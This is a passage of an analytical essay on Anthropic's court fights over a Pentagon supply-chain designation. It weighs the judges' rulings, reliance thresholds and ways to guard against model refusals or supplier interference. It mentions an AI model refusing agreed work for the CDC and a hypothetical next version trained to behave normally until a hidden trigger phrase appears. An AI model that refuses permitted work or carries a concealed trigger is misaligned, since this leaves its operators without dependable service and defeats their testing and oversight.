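The six-month extension damages the government's case less than it seems to, because a department that distrusts a supplier may still be worse off dropping it overnight. In the same way, the administrator may have to finish a weekend with an agent she will never use again. But the extension does undermine the claim that the matter was too urgent for a hearing. Lin's order makes a similar point about new versions, because the department decides when to install them and so could have heard Anthropic first.

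Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. It also depends partly on the government's failure to offer any evidence that the existing tests were inadequate. She did not find that testing would catch every hidden change to a model.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The other designation rested on a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so Anthropic had to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September, they upheld it by two votes to one.

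The 2018 law is broader, covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law's definition requires no bad motive. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

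Katsas answered the argument about access by saying that Anthropic can change how Claude behaves whenever it trains a replacement. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, he added that the military could not make do with old models "trapped in amber". In his view, Hegseth also did not have to examine every contractor's every use of Claude before making a clean break. The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

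Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" must mean something subversive and deceptive, because it appears in a list with verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". In her view, Congress did not write the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

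Her reading seems better to me, mainly because the majority's is so broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulating a product to deny its function, the definition fits them all, and the Secretary decides which of them to exclude. The majority could reply that Congress wanted the Secretary to have that discretion in matters of national security.

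The rulings don't formally contradict each other. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. In practice, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain but may not order its contractors to stop all dealings with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

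### How much doubt is too much

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the government's case without alleging sabotage. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, he argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system, and that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight.

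That uncertainty matters so much to an army because higher stakes raise the reliance threshold. If the administrator would lose 1,000 points instead of 6 by being left midway, because people would die, her threshold would rise from 0.625 to (4 + 1,000)/(10 + 1,000), or about 0.994. At those stakes, a 1 per cent chance that the supplier will interfere is enough reason not to rely on it, even if the supplier means well.

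But the threshold compares relying on a partner with the best alternative, and the Pentagon's alternative to Claude is another company's model. If that model is equally likely to stop, the high stakes are no reason to prefer it. According to Lin's order, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining objection was that it distrusted Anthropic.

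Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and the government could say that a supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses has less reason to interfere. But government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed. If so, Anthropic's agreement to all lawful uses would not have reduced the danger they described.

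Anthropic's strongest argument is that it told the department in advance what it would not permit. The two limits had been in force for the two years the department used Claude, and Anthropic says the department gave it only positive feedback in that time. The department could plan around the limits, much as the administrator can plan around an agent that never touches medical records. If the government penalises suppliers for stating their limits openly, the next supplier has a reason to build limits into its model without disclosing them, which is the kind of hidden interference the government says it fears.

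This argument works only as far as the limits are clear. The term "mass surveillance of Americans" is imprecise, and a commander may not know whether it covers a particular search of phone records. If Anthropic interprets the term, the department can no longer predict what the contract allows, but if the department interprets it, the limit may protect very little.

Either way, doubt about a supplier is a reason to buy from somebody else, but it doesn't by itself justify telling the housing finance agency to stop using Claude, or forbidding a defence contractor to use it for work unrelated to the military.

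### Refusal, intervention and prohibition

Michael's memorandum conflates three fears: that the model might refuse, that the supplier might intervene, and that the contract might forbid what the user wants to do. A customer can guard against each, but each requires different measures. The table divides supplier intervention in two because changing a model already running is very different from changing the next version.

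| Fear | Testing before use | A copy the supplier can't reach | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Finds common refusals, may miss rare ones | No help | The supplier must correct refusals of agreed work |
| The supplier disables or alters the running model | No help | Removes the danger | A promise of uninterrupted service, where the supplier keeps access |
| The supplier alters the next version | Finds open changes, may miss hidden ones | Helps while the customer keeps the old version | The right to keep the old version until the new one passes |
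| The contract forbids the use | No help | No help | Precise limits, someone to decide doubtful cases, time to change supplier |

**The model refuses.** The CDC had this problem with Claude, and would probably have found it by trying its own typical prompts beforehand. Rare refusals take more testing. If a model refuses one request in a hundred, a test of 300 prompts will catch at least one refusal about 95 per cent of the time. Detecting refusals at that rate may not be enough, because an operation that needs 200 answers from the same model would still have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one refusal. To detect a rate of one in a thousand as reliably, testers need about 3,000 prompts, all resembling the real work.

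No test of a model can show whether its maker will switch it off, but the customer can make that impossible by how it installs the model. The Pentagon's arrangement did so for models already in use. The next version remains a risk, because a developer could in principle train it to behave normally until it receives some unusual phrase, and testers who never type that phrase won't see the difference.

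The department could reduce this risk by keeping the old version running beside the new one for a while as a fallback. But the old version would gradually fall behind, which is what Katsas meant by amber. A second supplier is a better safeguard, unless both companies would withdraw for the same reason. For example, if both prohibited autonomous weapons, the second supplier could not help a commander who wanted such a weapon.

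Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see whether the department respected them, so a breach would not have stopped Claude partway through a task. Anthropic could only have gone to court or refused to supply the next model.

An agreement could therefore have dealt with much of the operational fear. Anthropic could have promised not to end its service during an operation and to give the department a fixed period to change supplier, as Amodei had in effect already offered. The two sides could also have named someone to rule on doubtful uses in advance, so that nobody had to call from the field. These terms would not have satisfied Hegseth, who objected to a private company having any veto. A more dependable model would not settle that disagreement, which is about who should decide how the military uses AI.

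The administrator has less protection than the Pentagon had. She uses Claude over the internet, so her supplier can cut off access at any time, and the commercial version has safeguards that can intervene while the agent is working. She could instead run a model with downloadable weights on the company's own server. No supplier could then switch it off, but the model might still refuse to convert the payment table, and its licence might still forbid some uses. The company would also have to keep the server running, and she would probably be responsible for that, even overnight.
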